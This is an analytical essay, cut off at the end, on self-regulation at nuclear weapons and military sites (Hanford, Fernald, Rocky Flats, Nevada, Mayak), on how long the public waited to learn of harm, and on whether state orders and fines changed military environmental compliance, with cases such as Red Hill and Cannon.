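Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which released iodine-131, a radioactive gas, through the stacks. It settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, where it can cause cancer. According to *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases* (2002), a summary by the federal health agency ATSDR, the site released about 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine (a curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second). Children under five received the highest doses.

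According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton appointed, Hanford's safety staff recognised the problem of radioactive iodine emissions early and did a great deal about it. They waited for favourable winds, let the fuel cool for longer so the iodine would decay, and from 1948 cleaned the exhaust with scrubbers. By 1949 daily emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. No outside regulator made Hanford do this, so it counts in favour of self-regulation.

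On 3 December 1949 the plant's operators deliberately undid these precautions. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the Air Force wanted to practise finding plutonium plants by the gases they give off. Hanford's emissions had become too low for this, since aircraft could detect them only within two miles. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which ran the site, therefore agreed on a larger release, later known as the Green Run.

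The plant dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the fuel held roughly 600 times as much of it as it would have after 90 days. The operators also left the scrubbers off, which normally caught an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine, and about 8,000 curies escaped.

The plan required weather that would keep the gas off the ground. The weather turned out bad, but Jack Healy of the safety staff decided to go ahead, and the gas hung over the area for several days. Readings on plants reached 400 times the level that scientists then thought would injure livestock if it persisted. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that the safety staff would resist doing it again.

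ACHRE concluded that the effects on public health were quite limited, though partly by luck, because nobody at Hanford yet knew that milk was the main danger. It also found little sign that the experiment had been useful. A 1952 report on atomic intelligence methods mentioned the Green Run only in a list of times someone had used a certain instrument.

Hanford's safety staff knew how to protect the neighbours and had a say in the decision about the release, but they worked for the organisation that wanted it, and nobody outside that organisation could object.

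### Secrecy and public relations

Hanford hid ordinary pollution as well as intelligence work. In 1946 a biologist from the site toured nearby farms with two security agents, posing as a Department of Agriculture expert. He told farmers he was testing a device that measured their animals' health, and held a radiation detector to the animals' thyroids when the owners weren't looking. He later recalled that news of radioactive iodine across the region would have had "a tremendous public relations impact". In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. The site published no figures on contaminated fish until many years later, partly to avoid alarm and partly because the figures might have revealed how much plutonium it made.

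The Army was similarly secretive in Utah. Between 1949 and 1952 its Chemical Corps scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the Dugway Proving Ground in 65 tests of radiological weapons, which are meant to contaminate land. The Corps asked a panel of outside experts to review the tests' safety. The panel's chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was a strong advocate of the weapons. ACHRE thought the panel as a whole dealt responsibly with the health risks. But Hamilton also worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters might discover the site, and wrote that public attention would be "most deleterious to the program". When he and the Chemical Corps later suggested announcing the tests, defence officials refused. Most of the public knew nothing about the tests until Congress's auditors reported on them in 1993.

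ACHRE accepted that the government had good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, but distinguished this from hiding the fact that people are at risk. The government had announced many atomic tests in advance without revealing how the bombs worked, and a similar warning at Hanford would have let families stay indoors or change what they ate.

The Hanford story came out through a newspaper, as Karen Dorn Steele, who covered the site, recounts in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. In 1984 a plutonium worker risked her security clearance to call Dorn Steele about a possible explosion. The resulting coverage brought calls and letters from Hanford's neighbours, and in 1985 a farmer, Tom Bailie, introduced her to a couple who kept a "death map" of local cancers and early heart attacks. Hanford's top radiation safety officer dismissed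 their worries but said the Energy Department had done no off-site studies.

The newspaper and several campaign groups requested Hanford's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and in March 1986 the department released 19,000 pages. They revealed the Green Run, though Goodman, who studied the government's deliberate releases, notes that officials did not acknowledge its intelligence purpose until 1993. In 1990 the government admitted that it had put the neighbours' health at risk. Thousands of them sued the contractors. Two people with thyroid cancer won jury verdicts in test cases, and the litigation ended in 2015 with modest, undisclosed settlements for some plaintiffs. The government had promised to cover the contractors' costs, so taxpayers paid about $100 million for the contractors' lawyers.

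### The Hanford thyroid study

In 1988 Congress ordered a study of whether the iodine had made people ill. For *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*, Davis, Kopecky and colleagues (2002) chose 5,199 people from 1940 to 1946 birth records in seven counties, some with heavy fallout from Hanford and some with very little. They learned what had become of almost 94 per cent of these people and examined 3,447 of them with blood tests and ultrasound. Two doctors who did not know the person's dose also felt each person's neck separately.

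Nobody had measured these people's exposure in the 1940s. The researchers therefore asked mothers and other relatives where each child had lived and how much milk the child drank, and fed the answers into a computer model of how iodine had spread. The model produced 100 possible doses for each person, and the main analysis used the middle one. The researchers then tested whether disease became more common as the dose rose:

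Probability of disease = background rate for the person's sex + slope × dose

None of the 14 conditions analysed had a slope significantly above zero; a slope of zero would mean that the dose made no difference. Twenty people had thyroid cancer, for which the estimated slope was 0.002 per gray (a unit of absorbed radiation), with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.017.

These results do not rule out some harm. The average dose was 0.174 gray, according to *Hypothyroidism after radiation exposure*, and 3,191 participants had dose estimates. Multiplying these two figures by the estimated risk per gray gives about one extra cancer in the group at the best estimate and about nine at the upper limit. Only 14 of the cancers in the main analysis were in people with dose estimates, so the study is consistent with Hanford having caused anywhere from none to more than half of them.

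The National Academies' *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* praised how the researchers had found and examined people but criticised their confidence in the result. The study relied on relatives to remember how much milk a child had drunk 40 to 50 years earlier, and 38 per cent of participants had no relative to interview. Thyroid disease also tended to be more common in the counties with less fallout, which could hide an effect of the iodine. On the researchers' own assumptions, the group should have had about 34 thyroid cancers, 15 of them from radiation. It had 20, which makes a large effect less likely, but that is too few cases to support a firm conclusion. The final report took more account of the uncertainty in the doses and reached the same conclusion as the draft.

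The CDC, the federal health agency that commissioned the study, says in its *HTDS Guide* that the findings "do not prove" that Hanford's radiation had no effect on health. Nor do the findings suggest that iodine-131 is harmless. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* reports that tens of thousands of children received thyroid doses above one gray after the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, and that the most exposed clearly developed more thyroid cancer. Chernobyl released about 67 times as much iodine-131 as Hanford.

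Many residents did not believe the study, even though its evidence was fairly reassuring. Friedman writes in *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* that the announcement of the draft results in January 1999 upset people in the region, including some members of the study's own advisory committee, who thought the researchers had overstated their certainty. ACHRE had already doubted that any federally funded study, however well done, would convince people like Bailie after decades of government secrecy.

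### Fernald

The uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, began work in 1952 under the name Feed Materials Production Center. Many neighbours assumed for years that it made animal feed, according to *The Benefits of Community Medical Monitoring at Nuclear Weapons Production Sites* (Gerhardstein and Brown, 2005). In 1984 the Department of Energy announced that a dust collector had released 300 pounds of enriched uranium oxide, and that three private wells had tested positive for uranium three years earlier. Over its working life, the plant released uranium dust into the air and more than 70 tons of uranium into a nearby river.

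The neighbours sued in January 1985. In 1989 a jury heard a shortened version of the case and recommended $136 million in an advisory verdict, and the two sides then settled for $78 million. The settlement covered 14,000 people who had originally claimed $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The department then announced that it had no funds to pay. The Justice Department had said it could not use a federal contingency fund because the neighbours had not sued the government itself, the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. Drops Appeal of Fernald Lawsuit* reported. The money eventually arrived. Workers won a separate settlement in 1994, which included medical monitoring and a $15 million fund. They alleged that the contractor had deliberately hidden the dangers, which it denied, according to the Deseret News' *Ex Uranium Workers Win 20 Million Settlement* (1994).

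Part of the neighbours' settlement paid for regular medical examinations, and 9,719 people had attended at least one by October 2004. Researchers compared their cancer rates with national and local rates and found more kidney cancer, prostate cancer and melanoma than expected. Regular examinations find cancers that other people's doctors miss, which weakens this as evidence of harm from the plant. The University of Cincinnati's *Background Information* also reports that for more than 60 per cent of the group, exposure from the plant added less than 3.2 per cent to the radiation everyone receives from natural sources. The estimate excludes uranium in drinking water, though, and about half the addresses had private wells.

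Radon may have been a greater danger than uranium dust, and reviewers for the National Academies concluded that it was. This radioactive gas, which can cause lung cancer, escaped from silos of radioactive waste. *Radon Exposure to the General Population of the Fernald Community Cohort* estimated exposures for 9,318 residents and found that 1,019 had at least one year in which the average exceeded 4 picocuries per litre, the level at which EPA recommends action. *Health Effects of Particulate Uranium Exposure* reported that lung cancer deaths among the plant's workers rose with uranium dose, but the increase was not statistically significant. There was a statistically significant increase in cancers of the small bowel and colon.

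The plant sealed the silo vents in 1979, and radon exposure fell sharply. Self-regulation therefore reduced what was probably the neighbours' largest exposure five years before they knew they had a problem. But until they knew, they could not ask why the plant had taken 27 years to seal the vents, or decide whether to keep drinking from their wells.

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear weapons. On 11 May 1969, plutonium caught fire inside a sealed cabinet and the fire spread through the building, but firefighters stopped it from burning through the roof. The Atomic Energy Commission assured the public that hardly any plutonium had left the site. To check this, a group of Colorado scientists led by the chemist Edward Martell tested soil around the plant. Early in 1970 they reported more plutonium outside the fence than the fire could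 explain.

The commission then acknowledged that most of the plutonium had come from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years. An earlier fire, in 1957, had also released some. Martell's group didn't need a security clearance or a legal right to documents, because the evidence was on land they could reach.

The second disclosure came on 6 June 1989, when FBI and EPA agents raided the plant to look for environmental crimes. An internal Energy Department memo from 1986 had already described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal. EPA could not sue the department over them, but its investigators could help search the plant with a warrant, and prosecutors could charge the contractor, Rockwell. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and was fined $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury later complained that prosecutors had refused to charge any individuals.

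There is again little evidence of illness. Colorado's health department compared cancer rates near the plant with those in the rest of the Denver area and found no overall excess. But neighbours who sued over the value of their property won a $375 million settlement in 2016.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The public knew that the government was exploding atomic bombs in Nevada, and people in Las Vegas could see the flashes, but families did not know how much radiation they were receiving. The Atomic Energy Commission warned makers of photographic film when fallout might spoil their products, but it did not warn parents about milk. By 1963 Harold Knapp, one of the commission's own scientists, had calculated that infants in parts of Utah could have received large doses to the thyroid.

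Some of these findings became public at the time, and researchers began examining local schoolchildren in 1965. *Childhood Thyroid Radioiodine Exposure and Subsequent Infertility in the Intermountain Fallout Cohort* (Stone, Stanford and colleagues, 2012) was still using data from that group. A law signed in January 1983 ordered the government to produce national estimates, but the National Cancer Institute did not publish them until 1997. They covered every county in the 48 contiguous states. In a preliminary comparison, Davis and colleagues found that many people in their Hanford study had received at least as much iodine-131 from Nevada as from Hanford. The Nevada tests released about 150 million curies of it, according to *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies*, roughly 200 times Hanford's total.

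The institute also estimated that the fallout would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of the people exposed, with a central figure of about 49,000. It calculated these figures by multiplying its estimated doses by the risk per unit of dose from other studies, mostly of children who had received X-rays, rather than by counting cases. The doses and the risk were both uncertain, so the top of the range is almost 19 times the bottom. Even the lowest figure is far larger than anything researchers have attributed to Hanford or Fernald, because the fallout reached so many people.

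### Mayak

The Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, Mayak, opened in the southern Urals in 1948. From 1949 to 1956 it poured about 2.75 million curies of liquid radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied about 28,000 villagers with water and fish. Surveys in 1951 showed how contaminated the river was. The authorities later moved about 7,500 people away, mostly without explaining why.

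On 29 September 1957 the cooling system of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded. About two million curies of radioactivity drifted over the countryside, and the authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people. The public outside the region heard nothing until November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist exiled in London, mentioned the disaster in the magazine *New Scientist*. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. Medvedev then supported it with papers by Soviet scientists who had studied contaminated lakes and animals but had been careful not to say where the radiation came from. In 1977 documents released under the American Freedom of Information Act showed that the CIA had known about an accident at the site for years. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

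Mayak provides the clearest evidence of deaths. Researchers who followed almost 30,000 people from the Techa villages found that cancer deaths rose with radiation dose. They attributed to radiation about one in forty deaths from solid tumours and more than half of the leukaemia deaths, which were far fewer. *Beyond Two-Stage Models for Lung Carcinogenesis in the Mayak Workers* used records up to 2008 for 25,757 of the plant's workers, including 895 who had died of lung cancer. Many of the workers had inhaled plutonium, but many also smoked, and researchers have urine measurements of plutonium for only about 40 per cent of those who worked in the plants where they could inhale it.

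### How long the public waited

For each exposure, the table gives the year it began, a year by which the operator certainly knew of the problem, and the year the public learned of it. Some operators may have known earlier, so the figures in the last column are minimums.

| Case | Exposure began | Operator knew | Public knew | Channel | Years from start | Years from knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
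| Hanford iodine | 1944 | 1946 | 1986 | Worker's tip, journalist, records requests | 42 | 40 |
| Green Run | 1949 | 1949 | 1986 | Records requests | 37 | 37 |
| Dugway weapons tests | 1949 | 1949 | 1993 | Congress's auditors | 44 | 44 |
| Techa river | 1949 | 1951 | 1989 | Government admission | 40 | 38 |
| Nevada iodine, national doses | 1951 | 1963 | 1997 | Study ordered by Congress | 46 | 34 |
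| Fernald uranium | 1952 | 1981 | 1984 | Department's announcement, then a suit | 32 | 3 |
| Rocky Flats plutonium | 1957 | 1957 | 1970 | Outside scientists' soil tests | 13 | 13 |
| Mayak explosion | 1957 | 1957 | 1976 | Foreign publication | 19 | 19 |
| Rocky Flats waste | By 1986 | 1986 | 1989 | Police raid | At least 3 | 3 |

In six of the nine cases, the operator knew about the harm at least 19 years before the public did, and the median gap is 34 years. The operator's own safety office did not disclose the harm to the public in any of them. An outside regulator was involved only once, when EPA agents joined the raid on Rocky Flats.

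Harm came to light most often through access to documents. Records requests exposed Hanford's releases and helped confirm Medvedev's story. In October 1986 the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens* (1986) also announced a staff report on government radiation experiments. But most of these channels needed somebody to raise the alarm first. At Hanford, a worker was willing to risk her job and a reporter had time to follow up the call.

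The cases are not fully independent, because five of the nine disclosures came between 1984 and 1989. In those years, an arms build-up revived interest in the American plants, the Chernobyl accident frightened people around the world, and the Soviet Union became more open. Without those events, some of the delays would probably have been longer.

### Private industry and wartime urgency

Defenders of the weapons plants can fairly say that private companies in the 1940s and 1950s were often no better. The Hooker chemical company buried toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, until 1953, and families had to leave their homes there in 1978. A private nuclear fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, had a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Claims Journal's *Pennsylvania Nuke Plant Makes $27.5M Settlement with Neighbors* (2008) reports that the plant's neighbours alleged they had inhaled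 radioactive dust for three decades, and that they settled with Atlantic Richfield for $27.5 million. A licence evidently does not guarantee clean air, but Apollo is a poor test of an independent regulator, because until 1974 the commission that licensed the plant was also promoting nuclear power and making bombs.

The weapons plants compare less well with private industry after 1970, when industry gained stronger outside regulators. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released between 15 and 24 curies of radioactive iodine, according to The Spokesman-Review, and the public heard about it within hours. Hanford was then still keeping secret releases that totalled more than 30,000 times as much. Fernald's neighbours waited three years to hear about uranium in local wells. At that time, the operator of a civilian reactor would have had to report a serious release to the Nuclear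 Regulatory Commission.

Wartime urgency explains more, but it cannot explain why Hanford turned off its scrubbers in 1949 or why it kept its wartime records from its neighbours until 1986. The plant released about 685,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1947, over 90 per cent of its total, and the worst year was 1945. The war ended that September. An Atomic Energy Commission panel soon concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate", and Hanford cut its emissions.

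### Sites without a history

Researchers study Hanford and Mayak because something went wrong there. A defence plant that controlled its waste and was honest with its neighbours would face no lawsuit, raid or congressional inquiry, and historians would probably not study it. These cases therefore show that self-regulation can fail badly and that the failure can stay hidden for decades, but they do not show how often this happens. The Navy's reactors may be a success, although most of the evidence comes from the Navy. All these cases involve radioactive material, though Camp Lejeune suggests that self-regulation of solvents can fail in a similar way.

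A fairer test would cover every American plant that processed uranium between 1950 and 1990, not just those that had scandals. Researchers could compare self-regulated plants with licensed ones that did similar work in the same years. For each plant, they would need to know how much uranium escaped per ton processed, when the managers found out and when they told the neighbours. If the self-regulated plants released no more uranium per ton and told the neighbours just as soon after finding out, defenders of self-regulation would have a strong case.

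The researchers would have to see classified records, because a plant that hid its releases well would otherwise appear to have released little. They would also learn more from comparing releases than from counting cancers. At Hanford, more than 3,400 medical examinations were not enough to establish whether the iodine had caused none of the thyroid cancers or most of them.

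## Do outside orders and penalties change what a military does?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board thought a fine between two federal agencies mostly moves money from one government account to another. But many state officials think penalties and deadlines make a commander pay for repairs that would otherwise wait for years. The best statistical study mainly covers local governments, and the federal compliance figures have gaps. Much of the evidence therefore comes from individual disputes between states and the military.

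### Public plants and private plants

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private plants that do the same work under the same laws. They expected the public plants to break the rules more often, because a company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. Regulators also gain less by penalizing a public plant, since it faces little competition and often has political allies who can get the penalty overturned.

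For air pollution, the study used EPA records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For drinking water, it used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89 per cent of these utilities. The study then estimated how much difference public ownership made, after allowing for factors such as a plant's size and recent record, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

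| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Unsafe or badly treated drinking water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failure to test water or report the results | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
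| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised that rate by about one percentage point. The gap between public and private facilities was widest for water testing and reporting, which depend more on the staff than on the quality of the local river.

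The study is also only indirect evidence about militaries, because the federal government owned just 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities, and the study did not separate military sites from civilian ones. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air sample to other kinds of plant, the public plants still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also did not test whether fines work. In most of their models, plants that regulators had punished one year were more likely to break the rules the next, presumably because regulators punish the worst offenders.

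### Federal sites before and after 1992

GAO's *Water Pollution* (1988) covered the 150 federal sites, many of them military, whose discharges posed the greatest risk to water. In an average quarter of 1986 and 1987, 20 per cent of the sites were breaking the main requirements of their permits, twice the rate for non-federal industrial plants. The Navy and the Department of Energy had the highest rates.

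Agency officials blamed the slow federal budget process. GAO checked this explanation in two EPA regions and found that about three-quarters of the repairs needed only staff time or money the site could already spend. It concluded that the sites gave pollution a low priority. If so, even a small penalty can work, because it only has to get the commander to give repairs a higher priority.

Outside pressure seems to have changed what Norfolk Naval Shipyard did. Virginia had recorded serious violations there for nine months when it referred the case to the state attorney general in March 1987. The shipyard corrected all of them within four months. Its staff put dye in the drains to trace an old, complicated network of pipes, and eliminated 25 wrong connections. Managers paid for one urgent project out of operating funds within months, instead of waiting two or three years for central money.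 At Anniston Army Depot in Alabama, officials set up a special committee four days after they received a draft state order. Sixteen months later, the committee had identified 369 tasks and completed 335.

At both sites, the work began before the state had a final order or a court judgment. But GAO chose these sites as case studies, so they may not be typical, and Norfolk officials said the state's referral only partly caused the work. Regulators seldom acted so firmly, taking enforcement action on time in only 8 of the 46 cases that required it. States were responsible for 18 of the late cases even though they could issue orders or sue, so regulators may not use the legal powers they have.

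The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 let states fine federal sites for hazardous waste violations. Its effect is hard to test because EPA began measuring serious hazardous waste violations at federal sites only in 1993, so there is no comparable figure from before the act. In the mid-1980s, GAO had found that EPA and the states rarely went beyond warning letters.

Compliance rose steeply after 1993, though sources disagree about the starting point. The share of inspected federal sites with no serious hazardous waste violation rose from 44 per cent in 1993 to 88 per cent by 1998 and later settled at around 90 per cent, according to FedCenter's *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage of the Federal Facility Compliance*, a page on a government website for federal environmental staff. *Report on federal facilities environmental compliance* (Siegel, 2004) quotes an EPA report that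 gave 55 per cent for 1993 and 94 per cent for 2002.

Water pollution offers a comparison, because Congress never let states impose punitive fines on federal agencies for it. The same EPA report showed federal compliance with water permits falling from 94 per cent in 1993 to 52 per cent in 2001. Siegel, who ran an environmental oversight group, noted that the trade newsletter *Inside EPA* had suggested the states' inability to impose these fines as a cause. The newsletter also suggested that regulators were inspecting less.

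Fines cannot explain all of these changes. GAO's figures imply that about 80 per cent of major federal sites complied with their water permits in 1986 and 1987, so compliance apparently rose to 94 per cent and then collapsed while the law on fines stayed the same. EPA's *Federal Facilities FY 2022 Annual Results* reported that the rate of serious water violations at federal sites later fell by 64 per cent between 2018 and 2022, and credited outreach and negotiated agreements. EarthVision Environmental News' *Federal Facilities Get Compliance Report Card* (2000) reported that compliance with air pollution law stayed between 84 and 90 per cent from 1993 to 1998. For most of that time, it was unclear whether states could fine a base for air pollution. The hazardous waste figures are still evidence that fines improve compliance, but only moderate evidence.

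The military's environmental fines are small compared with what it spends on compliance. The Department of Defense's *2003 Environmental Quality Annual Report to Congress* put the year's fines at $3.6 million, more than half of it in environmental projects instead of cash. The department spent $1.8 billion on complying with environmental law that year, 500 times as much. Regulators brought 233 new enforcement actions against it, 66 per cent fewer than in 1994, although inspections had increased. The department attributed the drop to its own audits, which found problems before the inspectors did. This explanation is compatible with deterrence, since a base has more reason to audit itself if an inspector can penalise it.

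Siegel offered a plausible explanation of how such small penalties could matter. He wrote that managers of federal sites find it difficult to get money for environmental work without a clear demand from a regulator. An order gives them an argument against everyone else who wants the same budget.

### Hanford's deadlines

In 1989 the Department of Energy, EPA and Washington State signed the Tri-Party Agreement to clean up Hanford, the plutonium site that had released radioactive iodine over its neighbours. The agreement set deadlines that the regulators could enforce, and the parties hoped to finish in about thirty years. The hardest task was to empty 177 underground tanks of radioactive and chemical waste and turn much of the waste into glass, which holds radioactive material in a stable form.

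The department missed deadlines, and the state sued. The case ended in 2010 with a consent decree, a settlement that a federal court enforces. Ten years later the department was on course to miss more deadlines, and The Spokesman-Review reported that the state proposed new talks because the department clearly could not comply. According to EPA (2025), the department had estimated the cost of the cleanup at $107 billion in 2016, but in January 2019 it raised the estimate to between $323 billion and $677 billion and moved the completion date to 2095.

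Mediated talks began in June 2020 and produced an outline in May 2023, according to the Hanford Site's *Holistic Agreement* (2024). In January 2025, the Washington Department of Ecology (2025) announced that the new milestones were in force and that the court had approved an amended decree. The U.S. Department of Energy must empty 22 tanks in one part of the site by 2040 and expects to start treating the most radioactive waste in 2033, according to the Weapons Complex Monitor. The department began turning less radioactive tank waste into glass in October 2025. The parties are considering a plan to mix 15 million gallons of that waste with grout, a kind of cement, and send it out of state.

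Hanford Challenge's *Holistic Agreement*, an account by a watchdog group, points out that some of the newly delayed deadlines depend on when the plant for the most radioactive waste starts making glass, which the group expected to take around 14 years. A deadline that depends on the plant's start date puts no pressure on anyone to finish the plant. The parties are also still negotiating smaller deadlines. In February 2025 the state drafted dates for building protective barriers over three groups of tanks, and the proposal was still on the agenda in January 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE-HFO TWO/WTP Tri-Party Agreement/Consent Decree Monthly Project Managers Meeting Minutes* (2026).

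The Hanford cleanup has fallen far behind its deadlines, but the deadlines let the state take the department to court and made the department renegotiate each delay instead of letting the date pass. That may be a substantial improvement, because for the 45 years before the agreement, the site's operators put waste in the tanks without any enforceable plan for removing it.

### The Red Hill order

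Hawaii got results much faster. The Navy stored fuel at Red Hill in 20 underground tanks from the Second World War, about 100 feet above Oahu's main aquifer. In November 2021, a month after the state imposed the fine that the Navy disputed, fuel got into the drinking water of Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam. Thousands of military families had to move to hotels. Even if the Navy had accepted the fine, it would have come too late to prevent the contamination.

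On 6 December the state health department issued an emergency order telling the Navy to stop operations and drain the tanks. The Navy admitted the fuel was its own but argued that the state had no power to make such demands, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Feds agree to stop fighting order to drain Red Hill*. The Navy lost a long hearing before the health department, which upheld the order on 3 January 2022. The next day Hawaii's four members of Congress urged the Navy to comply, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiʻi congressional delegation urges Navy to comply with fuel removal order* (2022).

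The government challenged the order in state and federal court in February. In March, with both cases pending, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin decided to drain the tanks and close Red Hill permanently. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser attributed the decision partly to "intense political pressure". The Justice Department then agreed to drop both challenges.

The state replaced its order on 6 May with one with closer deadlines. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2022) reported that the Navy had nine days to hand over an independent contractor's assessment of the facility and until 30 June to submit a plan for draining it. This time the Navy waived its right to a hearing. In June 2023 EPA added a consent order covering the draining, the closure and the safety of the base's water system. A military task force removed more than 100 million gallons of fuel, most of it in late 2023, about two years after the first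 order.

The order's effect is hard to separate from that of political pressure. The order gave Hawaii's politicians a specific demand to support, and the Navy had to defend its position at a public hearing while families were living in hotels. Yet the state had not won in court when Austin gave way, and without the political pressure the Navy might have kept litigating for years.

Damages came too late to affect the decision. In 2025 a federal judge awarded the first sixteen plaintiffs between $5,000 and $100,000 each, about $680,000 in total, according to EHN's *Red Hill fuel leak victims awarded limited payouts after federal court ruling*. The judge found the Navy liable but thought the evidence was too weak to link some illnesses to the November spill. By February 2026 the government had settled with 630 other plaintiffs and was asking the court to dismiss the injury claims of nearly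 1,000 service members, Law360's *Hughes v. The United States of America* reports. In April the court approved settlements for 119 children, according to Yurow's *Judge approves settlements for Hawaii children sickened by Navy jet fuel spill* (2026).

### PFAS at Cannon Air Force Base

New Mexico has been less successful with the Air Force. For years, firefighters at Cannon Air Force Base, near Clovis, trained with a foam containing PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals that researchers have linked to birth defects, liver disease and some cancers. The foam seeped into the groundwater. The New York Times (2026) reported that regulators quarantined the cows of a neighbouring dairy farmer named Schaap and withdrew his permit to sell milk, and that he later had the whole herd killed.

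Perkins (2025) reported in the Guardian that the Air Force accepts that its foam caused a four-mile plume of contamination but has refused to comply with most of New Mexico's orders. In 2020, however, it agreed to pay a settlement of nearly $250,000 for discharging water without a state permit and failing to give the state information about PFAS, according to OK Energy Today's *Air Force to pay $250,000 settlement over ‘forever’ chemicals at New Mexico* (2020).

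Around the start of 2025 the state demanded another $98,780 because the base had neglected a retention pond and had not reported a spill within 24 hours. By then the state had spent more than $12 million on its lawsuits over PFAS (OK Energy Today, *New Mexico targets Air Force Base over release of “forever” chemical*, 2025), over 120 times the new fine.

In 2025 New Mexico's legislature classified the foam as hazardous. This was shrewd, because Congress has agreed to state orders and fines most clearly for hazardous waste. The state sued again that June under the new law, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED and NMDOJ file new lawsuit against Air Force* (2025). A federal judge in South Carolina handling PFAS claims from across the country had just opened the way for New Mexico's older claim to proceed as a test case.

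In May 2026 the state and the Air Force announced a verbal agreement under which the state will lead groundwater sampling outside the base, and the Air Force will pay for the work and give technical help. Officials called this a "thawing" of relations (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials, U.S. Air Force agree to PFAS cleanup plan*). The Air Force says it has also treated more than 125 million gallons of contaminated water at Cannon (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances statewide PFAS cleanup across New Mexico*). But the agreement covers investigation more than repair, and a verbal promise would be difficult to enforce. The state, which began litigating in 2019, still wants a court to order water treatment, new supply lines and compensation for property owners.

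### Which orders worked

The size of the fine explains very little in these cases. Norfolk started its repairs before it faced any fine, and the order at Red Hill succeeded even though the fine failed.

Deadlines worked when they were close and the work was feasible, as at Norfolk and Red Hill. Many of Hanford's deadlines fall long after the officials who agreed to them will have retired. The source of the money also mattered. A shipyard commander could pay for new pipes from existing funds, but Hanford needs billions of dollars a year from Congress, which is not a party to the agreement.

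It probably also helps if one identifiable person can make the decision. Austin could close Red Hill with a single decision. At Norfolk, four environmental specialists had worked within the public works department without authority over most of the yard. The division that replaced them could require a workshop to correct a problem within three days, and it reported to the commander every week. Officials GAO interviewed also recommended rating managers on their environmental record, but could not give an example of this improving compliance.

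Public attention is the hardest factor to isolate. Fuel in the tap water of military housing in Hawaii caused an immediate scandal, while PFAS spread unnoticed under farmland in New Mexico. But Hawaii also had a stronger legal position, because Congress had expressly put federal fuel tanks under state rules.

The disagreement between the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits over air pollution fines could help settle whether fines work. Researchers could compare air pollution before and after the two rulings at bases in states where the Sixth Circuit allows such fines, including Tennessee and Ohio, and at bases in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where the Eleventh Circuit does not. They could use private plants in the same states to account for local trends. If pollution fell more at the bases that faced fines, relative to private plants in their states, the accounting objection would look weak.

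Researchers would need to measure emissions instead of recorded violations, because inspectors may look harder where they can impose a fine. There may also be too few bases for a clear answer. In May 2002 the Department of Defense began allowing bases to settle some air pollution penalties without admitting that they owed them, so some legally immune bases may have paid anyway.

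## Do civilian safety rules weaken readiness?

Norfolk Naval Shipyard could fix its drains without cancelling any training exercises. But other environmental laws apply to the beaches, deserts and seas where units train, and these can keep tanks off a trail or require a ship to turn off its sonar. Since 2002 the Department of Defense has argued that such rules leave troops less ready to fight. Congress had foreseen this conflict and put exemption clauses in most of these laws.

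### Who can lift the rules

The table draws on GAO's *Military Training* (2008), which compared the clauses.

| Law | Who decides | Required finding | Time limit | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, Clean Water Act, RCRA, Noise Control Act | President | Paramount interest of the United States | One year, renewable | Yearly, with reasons |
| CERCLA | President | Necessary to protect national security at a Defense or Energy Department site | One year, renewable | Within 30 days, with reasons |
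| Coastal Zone Management Act | President | Paramount interest of the United States | None | None |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | Secretary of Defense, after conferring with another department | Necessary for national defence | Two years, renewable | Within 30 days, to the armed services committees |
| Endangered Species Act | Endangered Species Committee | Necessary for national security | None | Usually none |

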